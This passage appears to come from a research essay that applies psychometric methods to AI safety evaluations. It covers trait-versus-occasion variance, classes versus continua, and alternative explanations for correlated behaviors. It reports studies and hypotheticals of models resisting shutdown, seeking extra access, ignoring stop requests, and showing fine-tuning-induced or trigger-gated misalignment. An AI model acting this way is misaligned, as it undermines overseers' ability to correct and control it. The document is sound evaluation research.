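The closest study is *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, which analyzed variants of each base model separately. Its three factors had congruence of at least 0.92 between each base model and the consensus of the other two, compared with 0.58 for the 95th percentile of random data. Two of the base models are versions of Qwen3.5-9B, but the third, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, had similar factors too. This is some evidence that different models respond to pressure on their behavior in similar ways. But the variants come from a mix of system prompts, examples in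 the prompt, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the factors describe how behavior changes when researchers alter a model. The behavior of an unaltered model may vary quite differently from one context to the next.

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) analyzed 74.9 million ratings of over 100,000 words by ten open-weight models. It split each rating statistically into the consensus of all models, the rating model's general tendency to rate high or low, that model's particular reaction to the word, and variation between repetitions. Each model's particular reactions formed a consistent pattern unique to that model. Evaluators could apply the same method to safety scenarios to learn whether models differ only in how often they misbehave or also in which situations lead them to do so.

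## Stable traits and passing states

A model's score in one context partly reflects how the model usually behaves and partly how it reacts to that context. Latent state-trait theory separates the two by dividing each score into a lasting trait, an effect of the occasion, and random error. Rolf Steyer and other psychologists developed the theory. *Latent state-trait theory and research in personality and individual differences* (1999) is one early statement of it, and *A Theory of States and Traits* (Steyer, Mayer and colleagues, 2015) revised the definitions. Evaluators can use the theory to estimate how much of a system's misbehavior would recur in other situations.

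### Trait, occasion and error

In the simplest version, a system's score on a test is

y = ξ + ζ + ε

*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* (Heo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the latent state as the average score a test-taker would get in one particular situation, and the trait, ξ (xi), as the test-taker's average across situations. The occasion part, ζ (zeta), is the difference between the state and the trait, and the error, ε, is the difference between the state and the actual score. For a language model, evaluators can estimate the latent state from repeated runs in fresh sessions.

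Three coefficients describe how the scores vary across test-takers:

- Consistency, Var(ξ) / Var(y), is the share of variance due to the trait.
- Occasion specificity, Var(ζ) / Var(y), is the share due to the occasion.
- Reliability is the sum of the two, or everything except error.

Suppose a shutdown test has a consistency of 0.35 and an occasion specificity of 0.40, which leaves 0.25 for error. If evaluators give it to many systems in one context and again in another, the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.35. The test's reliability is 0.75, even though the low correlation may make it look too noisy to use. *Operational method of reliability and content-validity analysis* notes that a measure of people can likewise be reliable despite a low retest correlation if it depends strongly on the situation.

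*Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* (Nacke and Mayer, 2025) formally defines another coefficient, which leaves out the trait and divides Var(ζ) by Var(ζ) + Var(ε). Here it is 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62, so 62 percent of the variation in one system's scores across contexts reflects real changes in how it tends to respond. This is useful when monitoring a single deployed model.

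### Two tests on two occasions

A single test can't separate an occasion effect from error, because both make a system's score change from one context to the next. Evaluators need at least two tests of the same behavior on at least two occasions. For example, they could write two versions of a stop request, A and B, and use both in a software project and in a hospital's scheduling system:

1. Version A in the software project and version B in the hospital share only the trait. Their correlation, 0.35, is the consistency.
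2. Versions A and B in the same context share the trait and the occasion, so they correlate at 0.75. Subtracting 0.35 leaves an occasion specificity of 0.40.
3. The remaining 0.25 is error.

If version A correlates more strongly with itself across contexts than with version B, its wording has a lasting effect of its own, called a method factor.

*Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* applied this calculation to a small sample by splitting a test of self-control into halves. It cites evidence that the estimates are nearly unbiased with as few as 10 test-takers, but they can still be very imprecise. With 24 AI models, for example, a single correlation of 0.35 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.66.

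Using only one measure per occasion can lead a model to underestimate reliability. In simulations by Heo and colleagues with an occasion specificity of 0.40, the underestimate was about 50 percent.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users and had GPT-4o estimate each user's scores on 26 psychological scales. They attributed 26 to 28 percent of the variance to differences between people and the other 72 to 74 percent to context, but that remainder also includes error. Counting error as context in the same way would raise the shutdown test's occasion specificity from 0.40 to 0.65. Harry and colleagues argue that noise can't explain their result, partly because it was so similar for all 26 scales. However, their two methods of extracting information from a post agreed poorly on individual scales, with an average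 correlation of 0.06, so the error may be large.

### Two behaviors

The same design can show whether two behaviors share a lasting source. *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models* describes a model in which each test has its own trait and the traits may correlate. A correlation near 1 means the tests measure essentially the same trait.

Suppose a test of access seeking has the same variance shares as the shutdown test, 0.35 for the trait and 0.40 for the occasion. The two tests correlate at 0.50 when evaluators run both in the same context, and at 0.14 when they run them in different contexts. The traits then correlate at 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40, and the occasion parts at (0.50 − 0.14) / 0.40 = 0.90. Most of the 0.50 correlation therefore comes from how each system reacts to the particular context. A battery that tests every behavior in one scenario can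 make the lasting connection between behaviors look stronger than it is.

### What averaging does

Benchmarks usually report an average over many situations. Averaging over n contexts divides the occasion variance and the error variance by n but leaves the trait variance unchanged. For the shutdown test:

| Scores averaged | Trait | Occasion | Error | Share due to trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run in one context | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 35% |
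| 100 runs in one context | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.0025 | 47% |
| One run in each of 10 contexts | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 84% |
| One run in each of 100 contexts | 0.35 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 98% |

Ten runs in different contexts measure the trait much better than 100 runs in the same context. If evaluators repeated the test in ten new contexts, the averages would rank the systems in much the same order, and this consistency could easily look like evidence of a stable goal.

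But the ten-context average is a poor predictor of what a system will do next. Its correlation with the score from a single run in a new context is 0.35 / √0.415 = 0.54, so it explains about 30 percent of the variance in that score. Even a perfect measure of the trait would explain only 35 percent.

The contexts must also be a varied sample. Suppose 0.20, or half, of the occasion variance comes from how each system generally behaves on coding tasks, and all ten contexts are coding tasks. Averaging doesn't reduce that part, so the average has a variance of 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.595. An evaluator would attribute 0.55 of it, or 92 percent, to the trait, but only 0.35, or 59 percent, would carry over to other kinds of work.

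### What counts as an occasion

For people, an occasion is usually a time of measurement, such as a Tuesday afternoon. For language models, evaluators have to decide:

| What changes | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| Random seed, with the same prompt | Error |
| Context, such as the task or the organization | Occasion |
| System prompt | Occasion, or a different test-taker |
| Model version | A changed test-taker |

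A new random seed does not change the situation, so differences between reruns are error by definition. The exception is a session with several tests, which counts as one occasion.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) instead proposes defining a model's trait as the whole distribution of its scores over repeated runs, including the variance. Models do differ in variance. On repeated personality tests, it was 1.4 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness and 14.6 for Llama 3.1 8B's neuroticism, although these figures come from different questionnaires. Recording the variance is useful, but an evaluator who calls it part of the trait can no longer distinguish an erratic model from one that responds to its situation.

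A system prompt that only describes the job creates an occasion, meaning a situation in which the same system is tested, while one that assigns a character, such as a ruthless executive, arguably creates a different test-taker. Evaluators also rarely choose system prompts at random. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* reports that the factors for some occasions can vanish from a statistical model's estimates when the situations differ in kind. In a study with people, for example, the first session differs from later ones because participants are still getting used to the procedure. An evaluator who compares no system prompt, a polite one and a hostile one should therefore report three separate results instead of an average.

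A new version of a model may have a different trait. One premise of *A theory of states and traits* is that "there is no person without a past", so the revised theory defines traits for a person at a particular time. Further training similarly adds to a model's past.

### Errors that don't repeat

In a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently AI models fail. They collected at least 30 responses to each question and split the error into two parts:

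error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average.

The study scored each unit test in its coding tasks as a yes/no outcome, using squared error. Under this scoring, a model that fails with probability p has error p, squared bias p² and variance p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that resists shutdown in 10 percent of runs would have an error-incoherence of 0.9. Rare misbehavior on a single test therefore always counts as incoherent, whatever causes it.

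Across many questions, error-incoherence depends on how the errors are spread. A model that gets the same one of ten questions wrong every time has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that gets each of two questions wrong half the time, and the other eight always right, has the same error rate but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Their main findings were:

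- Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. These questions also tended to be harder. But when the researchers compared runs on the same question, the longer runs were again more incoherent, with similar accuracy.
- Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.
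- Averaging several o4-mini answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as in the calculation for the shutdown test.

Some of the safety questions were about self-preservation. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it had one of the highest variances in the data.

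Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and won't reflect a stable goal. Their results are the most direct evidence so far against a single goal behind misbehavior, but most of their tasks test competence, because bias can only be measured against a known right answer. An agent can pursue the same goal every time and succeed only sometimes, just as a chess player who always wants to win loses some games. The researchers also believe that their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective, and they worry that bias would dominate where the objective is badly specified.

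Error-incoherence and consistency in latent state-trait theory also measure different things. If ten models each resisted shutdown in 90 percent of runs, their error-incoherence would be only 0.1, but their consistency would be zero because the models wouldn't differ from one another.

### Personality scores in different contexts

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how much context changes a model's answers to a personality questionnaire that scores five traits, each up to 60 points. They tested four models and two agent frameworks in six imagined places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six imagined life events, such as marriage or losing a job. The study produced 39,240 records.

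Repeated tests gave nearly the same scores when the prompt included no imagined situation, but scores could change considerably when it did. After a prompt about divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14. In the neutral condition, neuroticism scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and the agent framework AutoGen were all between about 28 and 33, so one sentence of context could change a model's score by more than these systems differed from each other.

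The exact sizes are uncertain, because a summary table in the paper gives Claude its smallest coefficient for divorce. The study also measured what models say about themselves when told to imagine a situation, so a model that answers like a recently divorced person may just be following the instruction. Instructions can have an even larger effect. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 on average when Yu and colleagues told it to be high in extraversion and 20.9 when they told it to be low.

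The published results are not enough to calculate consistency and occasion specificity. Still, the stable scores in the neutral condition show why repeating a test in one setting is a poor way to check whether a disposition is stable.

### A goal that depends on the situation

A goal can call for different behavior in different contexts. A person who wants to stay dry carries an umbrella only when rain is likely. Her behavior depends almost entirely on the weather, but one goal explains it. Similarly, a system with the goal to keep operating has little reason to resist a pause if it knows that the operator will restart it. High occasion specificity is therefore not evidence against a goal, nor is high consistency evidence for one, since a fixed habit also produces it.

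Suppose two systems resist shutdown in the following percentages of runs:

| Context | Goal to keep operating | Habit of finishing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown, task unfinished | 40 | 40 |
| Permanent shutdown, task finished | 40 | 2 |
| Temporary pause, task unfinished | 2 | 40 |
| Temporary pause, task finished | 2 | 2 |

Both systems average 21 percent and vary by 19 points in either direction, but they differ in what predicts the resistance. Evaluators should therefore specify before testing which contexts ought to increase the behavior if the system has the goal. Otherwise they could find some goal to fit almost any pattern.

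Evaluators also need to look at changes that all systems share. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) study simulated people and separate the response everyone has to a situation from the response specific to one person. They compared simulated people with real Reddit users and with respondents to a survey on recruitment for clinical trials, and found almost no person-specific signal in any of the simulations. Comparisons between AI systems miss a shared response, just as they miss a goal that all the systems share equally. If every model resists permanent shutdown 30 percentage points more often than a pause, that difference adds nothing to occasion specificity, so evaluators should report it separately.

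The objection doesn't apply to reruns of an identical prompt, because nothing in the situation has changed. When Sonnet 4 alternates between two answers about being disconnected, a goal that adapts to circumstances can't explain the difference. This suggests that no strong goal determined the model's answer, although a weak one could have influenced how often it gave each.

In a long agent session, a chance event early in one run, such as a failed command, can put the agent in a different situation from the other runs, where the same goal may require different actions. Differences in an agent's actions across long runs are therefore weaker evidence against a single goal than differences between its answers to the same question.

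## Kinds or degrees of misalignment

The latent variables discussed so far are matters of degree, so every system has more or less of them. Misalignment could instead be something a system either has or doesn't have, like measles. Perhaps most systems have no goal to keep operating and a few do. In that case the average score could be low even though misbehavior is severe in a few systems or a few situations.

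### Classes, factors and mixtures

A latent class model explains correlations by an unobserved category. Each system belongs to one class, the classes have different average scores, and within a class the tests are uncorrelated. Lubke and Muthén, in *Investigating Population Heterogeneity With Factor Mixture Models*, combine this idea with a factor model. With one factor, the combined model is

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, where η has mean α꜀ and variance ψ꜀ in class c

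A system belongs to class c with probability π꜀. With a single class, the model is the ordinary one-factor model. If every ψ꜀ is zero, systems differ only in their class, and the model is a latent class model. Between these two cases, some systems might lack the goal while the rest have it to varying degrees. Many versions assume that ψ꜀ is the same in every class, which *A factor mixture analysis model for multivariate binary data* (2010) calls a drawback. The assumption would be wrong for such a mix, because systems without the goal can't differ in its strength, while the rest do.

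As the example with two lineages showed, correlations can't distinguish two classes from one factor. This is also true when the classes differ in size. Suppose a share π of systems has the goal, and these systems score dᵢ higher on test i than the others, measured in standard deviations across all systems. The correlation between two tests is then

rᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ

This gives the same correlations as the one-factor model with λᵢ = dᵢ√(π(1 − π)), where π is the share of systems with the goal and dᵢ is how many standard deviations higher they score on test i than the rest. If 20 percent of systems have the goal, the square root is 0.4, and the four tests' loadings of 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 correspond to differences of 1.75, 2.25, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations.

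Lubke and Neale credit David Bartholomew with the general result that a model with K classes and a model with K − 1 factors imply the same correlations. They warn that researchers who consider only class models may find too many classes. For example, *Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* sorted staff into three profiles, but a two-factor model of the same answers had a better (lower) BIC, 5,676 versus 5,733.

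Mixture item response models use classes to model individual choices. According to the review *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), classes can differ in how θ is distributed, or in how they respond to particular items at the same θ. The second difference would be more useful evidence of a goal. For example, two classes might resist shutdown equally often overall, but one mainly when the shutdown is permanent.

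### Meehl's taxometric methods

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric methods to test whether a trait is continuous or divides people into real categories, which he called taxa. One of these procedures, MAMBAC, stands for "mean above minus below a cut". For two tests of the example battery, it works as follows:

1. Sort the systems by their scores on one test, such as access seeking with tools (x₆).
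2. Cut the sorted list near one end.
3. Subtract the average shutdown score (x₃) of the systems below the cut from the average of those above it.
4. Move the cut along the list, repeat the subtraction, and plot the differences.

If there are two classes, the curve peaks at the cut that separates them best. If the trait is continuous, the curve dips in the middle, because the difference is largest when the cut isolates one extreme. The table gives the expected differences, in standard deviations, for two tests that correlate at 0.5. In the first case, the systems form two equal classes whose averages are two within-class standard deviations apart. In the second, the scores are normally distributed.

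| Systems above the cut | Two classes | Continuum |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Real curves are harder to interpret because a small class moves the peak toward one end, where a continuum also gives high values. Researchers therefore simulate two comparison data sets, one with classes and one without, and calculate a comparison curve fit index (CCFI). A value above 0.55 favors classes, a value below 0.45 favors a continuum, and anything between is ambiguous. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* studied more than 3,800 teenagers and found CCFIs of 0.355 with MAMBAC and 0.320 and 0.289 with two other procedures, so the trait appeared continuous.

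### Why counting peaks is not enough

Two classes don't always produce two peaks in a plot of the scores. Two equally large classes with normally distributed scores and the same spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The averages of the two classes in the table are exactly two standard deviations apart, so a plot of each test's scores would have a single broad peak.

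A continuous trait can also produce two peaks in the distribution of how often systems show a behavior. Suppose θ is normally distributed and an item has a difficulty of 0 and a high discrimination of 3. About 23 percent of systems would show the behavior in fewer than 10 percent of trials, and another 23 percent in more than 90 percent. Only 5 percent would fall between 45 and 55 percent. The steep response curve pushes most systems toward 0 or 100 percent, although no boundary in θ divides them into two groups.

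Researchers can also create classes by mixing two distinct groups in one sample, as Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) note in *Dimensions over categories*. In the two-lineage example, a taxometric analysis might only recover the lineages.

### Most human traits are continuous

Haslam and colleagues combined 317 taxometric findings from 183 articles on personality, mental disorders and other differences between people. About 76 percent of the findings favored a continuum, 17 percent favored classes, and the rest were ambiguous. The overall CCFI was 0.40. The most plausible classes were alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia.

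Earlier studies had found classes more often. Haslam and colleagues counted 58 percent of the findings that did not use the CCFI as favoring classes. They conclude that many of these findings were spurious, because researchers usually judged the curves by eye.

These results are a reason to doubt claims about types of people, but AI systems may be different. A typical human trait is probably shaped by many small influences, which together would produce a continuum. A single fine-tuning run can change a model's behavior across many situations, which makes separate classes easier to create.

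Taxometric studies also need large samples. The median sample size in the data that Haslam and colleagues reviewed was about 960 people, far more than the 24 models that Petrova and Burden tested. Evaluators can produce thousands of contexts or sessions for one model, so these methods are more practical for studying differences within a model than differences between models.

Classes and degrees can also coexist. *Kinds versus continua* (2016), a review of methods for studying mental disorders, argues that the two hypotheses can both be true or both be false, and that the same construct may be continuous in some people and categorical in others.

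### Three places where a class could lie

Suppose evaluators find misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, averaged over several models and prompts. Classes could produce this average in three ways:

| Where the class lies | How the average could arise | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | One model in five misbehaves in every answer | A rate for each model and training run |
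| Between contexts | One prompt in five always brings out misbehavior | A rate for each prompt |
| Between responses | A model takes on a misaligned role in a fifth of its runs on the same prompt | Several answers from each run |

Models can differ sharply even when their training differs only in the random seed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. During training, the system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This is inoculation prompting, which gives a harmless reason for unwanted behavior so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. When the researchers later used the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so in up to 90 percent of responses, so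 an average would describe neither set of copies. Nine usable copies are too few to show whether models divide into two groups or spread evenly between the extremes.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misbehavior that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues. They studied it in models with emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

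In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent were when they mentioned boredom on a fishing trip.

The effect was stronger with computer code. After fine-tuning on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent, even in models trained on 90 percent insecure code.

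A trigger can form even when the training data contains no harmless examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open-weight models only on harmful medical advice, with an instruction in every prompt to put the response inside certain tags. When prompts included this instruction, 12.2 to 22.8 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0 to 1 percent without it.

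These results suggest two classes of context without a sharp boundary between them. For one model, the original instruction produced misaligned answers 21.8 percent of the time, and two paraphrases produced them 11.2 and 10.0 percent of the time. Saxena also found that models trained on risky financial advice misbehaved in 6 to 16 percent of answers without any trigger. The rate seems to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the training data, which is a matter of degree.

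Averaging over questions can hide such patterns. In the insecure-code experiment, the overall rate under the Python prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on a question that offered the model one wish, the rate fell over part of the range. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three mixtures to check that this wasn't noise.

Evaluators will probably miss a rare hidden trigger. If the trigger occurs in one context out of 1,000, a random set of 200 contexts has an 82 percent chance of not including it. But if 10 of the 200 contexts contain it, and it raises all nine scores in the battery, a factor analysis over contexts will find one factor.

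That factor would describe a real common cause, since the triggered models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on topics unrelated to their training. It would still be weak evidence of a goal, because a Python string, unlike the threat of permanent shutdown, has no obvious bearing on any outcome a model might pursue. Such triggers look more like learned associations.

### One misaligned answer in five

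Even with the trigger present, most answers in these experiments were normal. A model that gives a misaligned answer to the same question 20 percent of the time may be mildly misaligned every time it answers, or fully misaligned a fifth of the time.

The published rate of misaligned answers usually can't show whether a model's answers fall into distinct kinds or vary by degree, because it only counts answers past a cutoff. Saxena had an AI judge score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100 and counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. If a model's scores are normally distributed around 40 with a standard deviation of 12, about 20 percent of its answers fall below 30. The rate is also 20 percent if 80 percent of its answers score about 90 and the rest about 10. Evaluators could tell these cases apart by publishing all the scores, although a judge that tends to give extreme scores could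 produce two peaks even if the answers vary by degree.

Severe answers could still be unconnected lapses. If the model takes on a role, its misbehavior should cluster within sessions, so evaluators need to ask several unrelated questions in one session. The table compares a model that has a 20 percent chance of misbehaving in each answer with one that adopts a misaligned role in 20 percent of sessions. The second model misbehaves in 90 percent of answers in that role and 2.5 percent otherwise, so both models misbehave in 20 percent of answers overall.

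| Result of a session | Same chance in every answer | A role in a fifth of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the first two answers misaligned | 4% | 16% |
| No misaligned answers out of ten | 11% | 62% |
| At least eight misaligned answers out of ten | Less than 0.01% | 19% |

Misaligned answers may also cluster because a model reads its earlier answers, and one bad answer may make the next more likely. Evaluators can check this by inserting a misaligned answer into an otherwise normal session. If the inserted answer leads to as much later misbehavior as one the model wrote itself, the clustering probably comes from imitating the transcript.

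Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to a prompt 20 percent of the time. With fixed weights, it computes the same probabilities for the first word each time, so it can't begin some answers in one role and others in another. The answers differ only because the software picks words at random according to the model's probabilities. To test whether the opening words establish a role, evaluators could stop 100 answers after 20 words, before their content is clear, and have the model finish each one 50 times. If the opening words do establish a role, about 20 of the openings should nearly always lead to misaligned answers and the others almost never. If they don't, most openings should lead to misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time.

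Evaluators with access to a model's probabilities can also compare questions without sampling answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) records a misaligned preference when the model gives a misaligned response a higher probability than the matching aligned one. If these are the only two possible responses, a model with a 20 percent chance of misbehaving on every question would never show a misaligned preference, while one that always misbehaves on a fifth of the questions would show one on that fifth.

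*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) records the size of a model's preference between aligned and misaligned responses, as well as its direction. For each question, it subtracts the average log-probability per token of the aligned response from that of the misaligned one, then measures how much fine-tuning changes this difference. A small shift on all questions would suggest a general change in degree, while a large shift on a few would suggest misalignment limited to a class of contexts. The score doesn't directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned answers, so the paper measures that separately.

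Dubiński and colleagues report rates for individual questions and differences between training seeds, which helps identify classes that distinguish contexts or models. But they and Saxena sampled answers to each question separately, so their results can't show whether one role produces several kinds of misbehavior in the same session.

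## Other explanations of correlated behavior

Psychologists call the pattern in which nearly all the tests in a battery correlate positively a positive manifold. Test scores can form a positive manifold, and even fit a one-factor model exactly, when no single quantity produces them, although researchers usually treat the pattern as evidence of a common cause. Intelligence researchers have worked out several ways the pattern can arise without one, and each has a plausible counterpart in language models.

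### Overlapping components

From 1916 on, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that intelligence tests correlate because each test draws on many small components of the mind, which he called bonds. Two tests that use some of the same bonds will correlate, even if no bond amounts to general intelligence. *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux's critical account of Thomson's dispute with Spearman, traces the theory to experiments with dice. For example, if two players each add up ten dice and four count for both, their totals will correlate at 0.4.

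Suppose the AI systems in the example battery differ in N small components, which vary independently and equally. Each test uses a random fraction pᵢ of them, and the score is their sum:

1. Test i uses pᵢN components, so its variance is pᵢN.
2. Tests i and j share pᵢpⱼN components on average, which is their covariance.
3. Their correlation is therefore pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ).

This is the one-factor rule with loadings of √pᵢ. If x₂, x₃, x₅ and x₆ use 49, 81, 36 and 64 percent of the components, their correlations are close to those of four tests that load 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 on a goal, provided there are many components. With 100 components, the correlation of 0.63 between x₂ and x₃ would vary by about 0.03 from one random selection to another, and with 10,000 by about 0.003.

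*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the theory. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, calls Thomson's model and Spearman's "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

Tredoux objects that Thomson only divided general intelligence into pieces, since any bond, or component, can contribute to any test. The algebra partly supports him. The total of all N components correlates with test i at √pᵢ, and the tests are on average uncorrelated among systems with the same total. The total therefore behaves like a general factor. But two systems can reach the same total with different components, and nothing in the model makes the components work toward one outcome, as a goal would.

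The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised a second objection. If overlap explains the correlations, narrow tests should have low loadings because they use few components, yet some narrow intelligence tests have high loadings. Evaluators could check for the same pattern in the example battery. Answering a multiple-choice question about shutdown (x₁) presumably uses fewer of a model's components than continuing a long task after a stop request (x₃), so equally high loadings on the two tests would count against the overlap explanation.

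In a language model, the components could be circuits, parts of the network that do a particular job. A circuit that recognizes when an overseer is speaking might affect both whether the model resists shutdown and whether it withholds information. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of network activity that control a model's character traits, and such a pattern could be one component among many.

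The components could also reflect what models learned from the same texts. Language models train on overlapping internet text, so their benchmark scores may correlate because of shared data instead of a shared mechanism (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). As with a goal that every system shares, this explains the correlations only if the models differ in how much they learned from those texts.

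### Behaviors that strengthen one another

Abilities may also start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, call this mutualism and describe it with an equation that ecologists use for interacting species:

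dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose there are three abilities and every Mᵢⱼ is 0.2. A person with limits of 3, 3 and 3 ends up at 5 on each ability. A person with limits of 9, 3 and 3 ends up at 11.7, 6.7 and 6.7, so one high limit raises all three abilities. Across many people whose limits are uncorrelated and vary equally, each pair of abilities correlates at 0.5.

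Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities under three conditions:

| Condition | Limits (K) | Mutual help (M) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | Unrelated | 0 | Correlations near 0 |
| A general factor | Correlated at 0.5 | 0 | Correlations near 0.5, and one factor fits |
| Mutualism | Unrelated | 0.05 | Correlations near 0.5, and one factor fits |

They also divided the abilities into four groups, with more help within groups (0.08) than between them (0.02). A model with four group factors and a general factor then fitted the data, so a hierarchical structure isn't evidence of a common cause either.

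Safety-relevant behaviors could also reinforce one another during training. An agent that collects extra permissions can finish more tasks after a stop request, so rewarding finished tasks would reward ignoring the request more often. An agent that keeps working after a stop request meets more obstacles that extra permissions would remove, so seeking access would be rewarded more often too. Both behaviors would become more common even if the agent began with no goal that connects them. This account is hypothetical, but it requires only an ordinary reward for completing tasks.

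Under mutualism, an ability can have a high loading because it influences the others or because they influence it. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues first made one ability strongly influence all the others, then made all the others strongly influence it. That ability had the highest loading both times. So strategic deception, which had one of the highest loadings in Petrova and Burden's data, may be a source of the other behaviors or a result of them.

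### Direct influence and equivalent models

Behaviors can also influence one another directly within a session. An agent that has opened files outside its task has something to withhold from its overseer, and an agent that has withheld something may resist a shutdown that would lead to an inspection. Network models represent these links without a latent variable. The best known is the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. If each behavior xᵢ is 1 when present and −1 when absent, and all the links have the same strength ω (omega), the probability of a pattern of behaviors is proportional to

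exp(ω × the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs)

A positive ω makes patterns more likely when the behaviors agree. For four behaviors that each occur in half of all sessions:

| Behaviors shown in a session | No links | Links of ω = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 22% |
| One | 25% | 19% |
| Two | 38% | 18% |
| Three | 25% | 19% |
| All four | 6% | 22% |

With the links, every two behaviors correlate at 0.38. An evaluator might infer that something general makes some sessions bad and others good.

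A latent-variable model gives exactly the same percentages. In 2016, Joost Kruis and Gunter Maris showed that the Ising model has several mathematically equivalent forms, including one with a common cause. For the four behaviors, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let s be the sum of the four values. The sum of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs is (s² − 4)/2, so the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(ωs²/2).
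2. If z has a standard normal distribution, exp(ωs²/2) is the average of exp(√ω × zs) over all values of z.
3. For a fixed z, exp(√ω × zs) is a product with one term for each behavior. The behaviors are therefore independent once z is known, as they are in a latent-variable model.
4. The probability of each behavior at a given z is σ(2√ω × z). This is the two-parameter item response model with a difficulty of 0 and, for ω = 0.25, a discrimination of 1.

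The latent-variable version is unusual only in that z has a flatter distribution than a normal curve. Kruis and Maris also described an equivalent form in which the behaviors have a common effect instead of a common cause. For example, if a company published mostly the logs of sessions that were entirely clean or very bad, the four behaviors would correlate in the published logs even if they were unrelated across all sessions.

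In 2018, Maarten Marsman and colleagues explained the connection between Ising networks and item response models in more detail. A network of n behaviors with links of unequal strength usually requires several latent variables, but never more than n − 1.

Some mutualism models are also equivalent to factor models. According to van der Maas and colleagues, a model in which all abilities help each other equally is equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings, but one in which abilities help each other in a circle is not equivalent to any factor model. For example, if four behaviors each strengthen their two neighbors in a circle with M = 0.2, neighbors correlate at 0.43 and opposite behaviors at 0.24. A one-factor model requires the product of the correlations within two separate pairs to be the same however the four behaviors are paired, but here the three products are 0.18, 0.18 and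 0.06. Fit can therefore rule out a particular model, but it can't distinguish between equivalent models.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

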